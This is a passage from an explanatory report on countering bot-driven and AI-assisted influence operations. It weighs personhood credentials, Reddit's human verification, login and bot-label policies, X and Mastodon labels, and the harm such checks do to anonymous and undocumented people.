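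Privacy makes stolen credentials harder to cancel. If the issuer doesn't know which key belongs to which person, it can't tell which one to cancel when someone loses her phone. Backup codes would help, and so would short expiry dates, which limit how long a stolen credential works. An issuer that replaces lost credentials too easily would let people collect several.

A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and a website couldn't tell these from real ones. This matters especially for influence operations, because governments are both the most natural issuers and the sponsors of many campaigns. Regular audits might catch some cheating. A site could also notice if it had more accounts from one country's issuer than the country has adults, but a state that needs only 10,000 fake citizens would stay far below that limit.

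A site could refuse credentials from governments it doesn't trust, but that would shut out those governments' citizens, including people who oppose them. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each of which gives a person one credential. If a site accepts five issuers, one person could have up to five accounts, which is still few enough to slow down an operator. But a single corrupt issuer can let in an unlimited number of fake accounts.

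The owner of a credential can also let an AI agent write everything, because the credential only limits how many people the agent can pretend to be. Credentials make mistaken bans more serious too, because the person banned can't quietly open another account.

Worldcoin, the largest system of this kind, had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. It identifies people by their irises, and its credential is called World ID. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company that develops Worldcoin. Adler and two of his co-authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper states that it endorses no particular system.

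### What platforms had done by late 2026

Reddit has gone further than most platforms. On March 25, 2026, it published a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), the post announced labels for permitted bots, continued removal of spam, checks on accounts that behave like bots, and better tools for reporting them. Reddit said it was not verifying everyone. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* explains that Reddit looks at signals such as how quickly an account tries to post. Writing posts with AI doesn't break Reddit's rules, though individual forums may forbid it.

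*Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that Reddit asks suspected bot accounts to verify with a passkey or a biometric service such as Face ID or World ID, and restricts those that fail. Unlike World ID, a passkey can't show that the person hasn't already verified another account. Unless Reddit limits how many accounts each device can verify, an operator who spends 15 seconds on each could verify 1,000 accounts in about four hours.

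The checks also depend on Reddit first suspecting an account, which is Novaknown's main criticism. A slow, careful account may never be checked. But because a check is milder than a ban, Reddit can use it on weaker evidence. Reddit doesn't seem to have published how many accounts have had to verify or how many have failed. It removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, but that figure doesn't show how many it misses.

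In October 2026 Reddit announced that people would have to log in to read the site. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026), chief executive Steve Huffman said a key reason was to curb unauthorized scraping and automated traffic. Operators who post already have accounts, so the main effect on them may be that a new account that never posts will look less unusual, because every reader will need an account.

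X now shows an account's country of origin. If readers paid attention to the label and operators couldn't fake it, a campaign aimed at Japan would need Japanese accounts and have to pay Japanese prices for them. The Cambridge team supports such labels but points out that many of the sellers it studied already offer ways around them. X also requires a unique phone number from Community Notes contributors. This puts the barrier where the number of accounts matters most, though a phone number may cost an operator only 10 cents.

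Smaller companies may not be able to keep up. Digg, which hoped to compete with Reddit, shut down in March 2026 because it couldn't control its bots, according to PoweredByAI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new 'human verification' requirements* (2026).

### Who gets shut out

Every barrier that stops fake accounts also stops some people. Identity checks are most threatening to those who speak anonymously. In December 2026 Reddit announced age checks for users it believes to be under 18. Reddit said most adults would not have to do anything, but many users threatened to delete their accounts if they had to show government ID (Sanders, 2026, *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement*). They also distrusted Persona, the company that handles the checks. These checks had nothing to do with bots, but a platform that asked everyone for identity documents to stop influence operations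 could expect the same response.

Personhood credentials are partly a reply to this objection, since the website never learns the person's name. Adler and colleagues argue that without a private way to check that users are human, platforms will turn to more intrusive methods. They mention a Chinese government proposal to tie people's online activity to their legal identities.

Dissidents may not find this reassuring. They would have to trust cryptography that few people can check, and someone who fears that her government can trace her will keep quiet whether or not it can. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. If readers then learn to treat unverified accounts as probable bots, the critics lose credibility without anyone deleting a post. A voluntary scheme doesn't fully solve this. Adler and colleagues expect honest owners of AI agents to verify them, which would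 make unverified agents look suspicious. By the same reasoning, people who have good reasons not to verify themselves would look suspicious too.

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees often lose theirs. Issuers could accept biometrics or vouching instead of documents. Almost everyone has an iris or a fingerprint, but biometric systems can be less accurate for some groups, and many civil liberties organizations oppose them. Such a credential might even leave some people better off, since an estimated 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions.

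Fees exclude some people with low incomes. A dollar a year is little in New Zealand but a real expense for some people in the Philippines, and others have no card to pay with. A platform could offer a free alternative, such as a waiting period or a personhood credential. Operators would then choose whichever route was easiest for them, so the fee would deter them no more than the alternative does.

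The least harmful option is probably to let anyone post and reserve the strictest checks for actions the platform counts when deciding what trends. An unverified activist could still publish a video, but votes and shares from unverified accounts would carry less weight. An influence operator could also post without verification, but could no longer easily use unverified accounts to make a fringe view look popular.

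### Bots that declare themselves

Many automated accounts are useful, such as those that post weather warnings or help moderate a forum. Under Reddit's rules, permitted automated accounts carry an [App] label, which developers can register to get. The label appeared on their profiles from March 31, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). X also labels useful bots. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has a box marked "This is a bot account", and its code of conduct requires bot accounts to have it ticked and to name their owner.

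Bot labels make enforcement simpler. Once honest bots have an easy way to register, a platform can act against undeclared automation without judging what an account posted or breaking useful bots. Covert operators won't label themselves, so the platform still has to find the undeclared accounts. Radivojevic and colleagues left Mastodon's bot box unticked, and the moderators didn't notice. The platform also has to decide how much help from AI turns a person's account into a bot, since someone who uses a model to write in a second language is still expressing her own views.

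Adler and colleagues suggest that people could link their AI agents to their personhood credentials. An agent could then show that it acts for a real person without revealing who that person is, and a platform could limit how many agents each person runs. If an agent broke the rules, its owner would temporarily lose the right to verify other agents.

Schroeder and colleagues would also label accounts that haven't declared themselves. They want platforms to offer optional "AI shields" that mark posts probably written by a swarm and let users hide them or rank them lower. The scoring could run on the user's own device to protect privacy. They warn that swarms could mount another Sybil attack by filing false reports to get their opponents labeled and their own propaganda cleared. Real people would sometimes be labeled too, and anyone who wanted to discredit them could point to the label.
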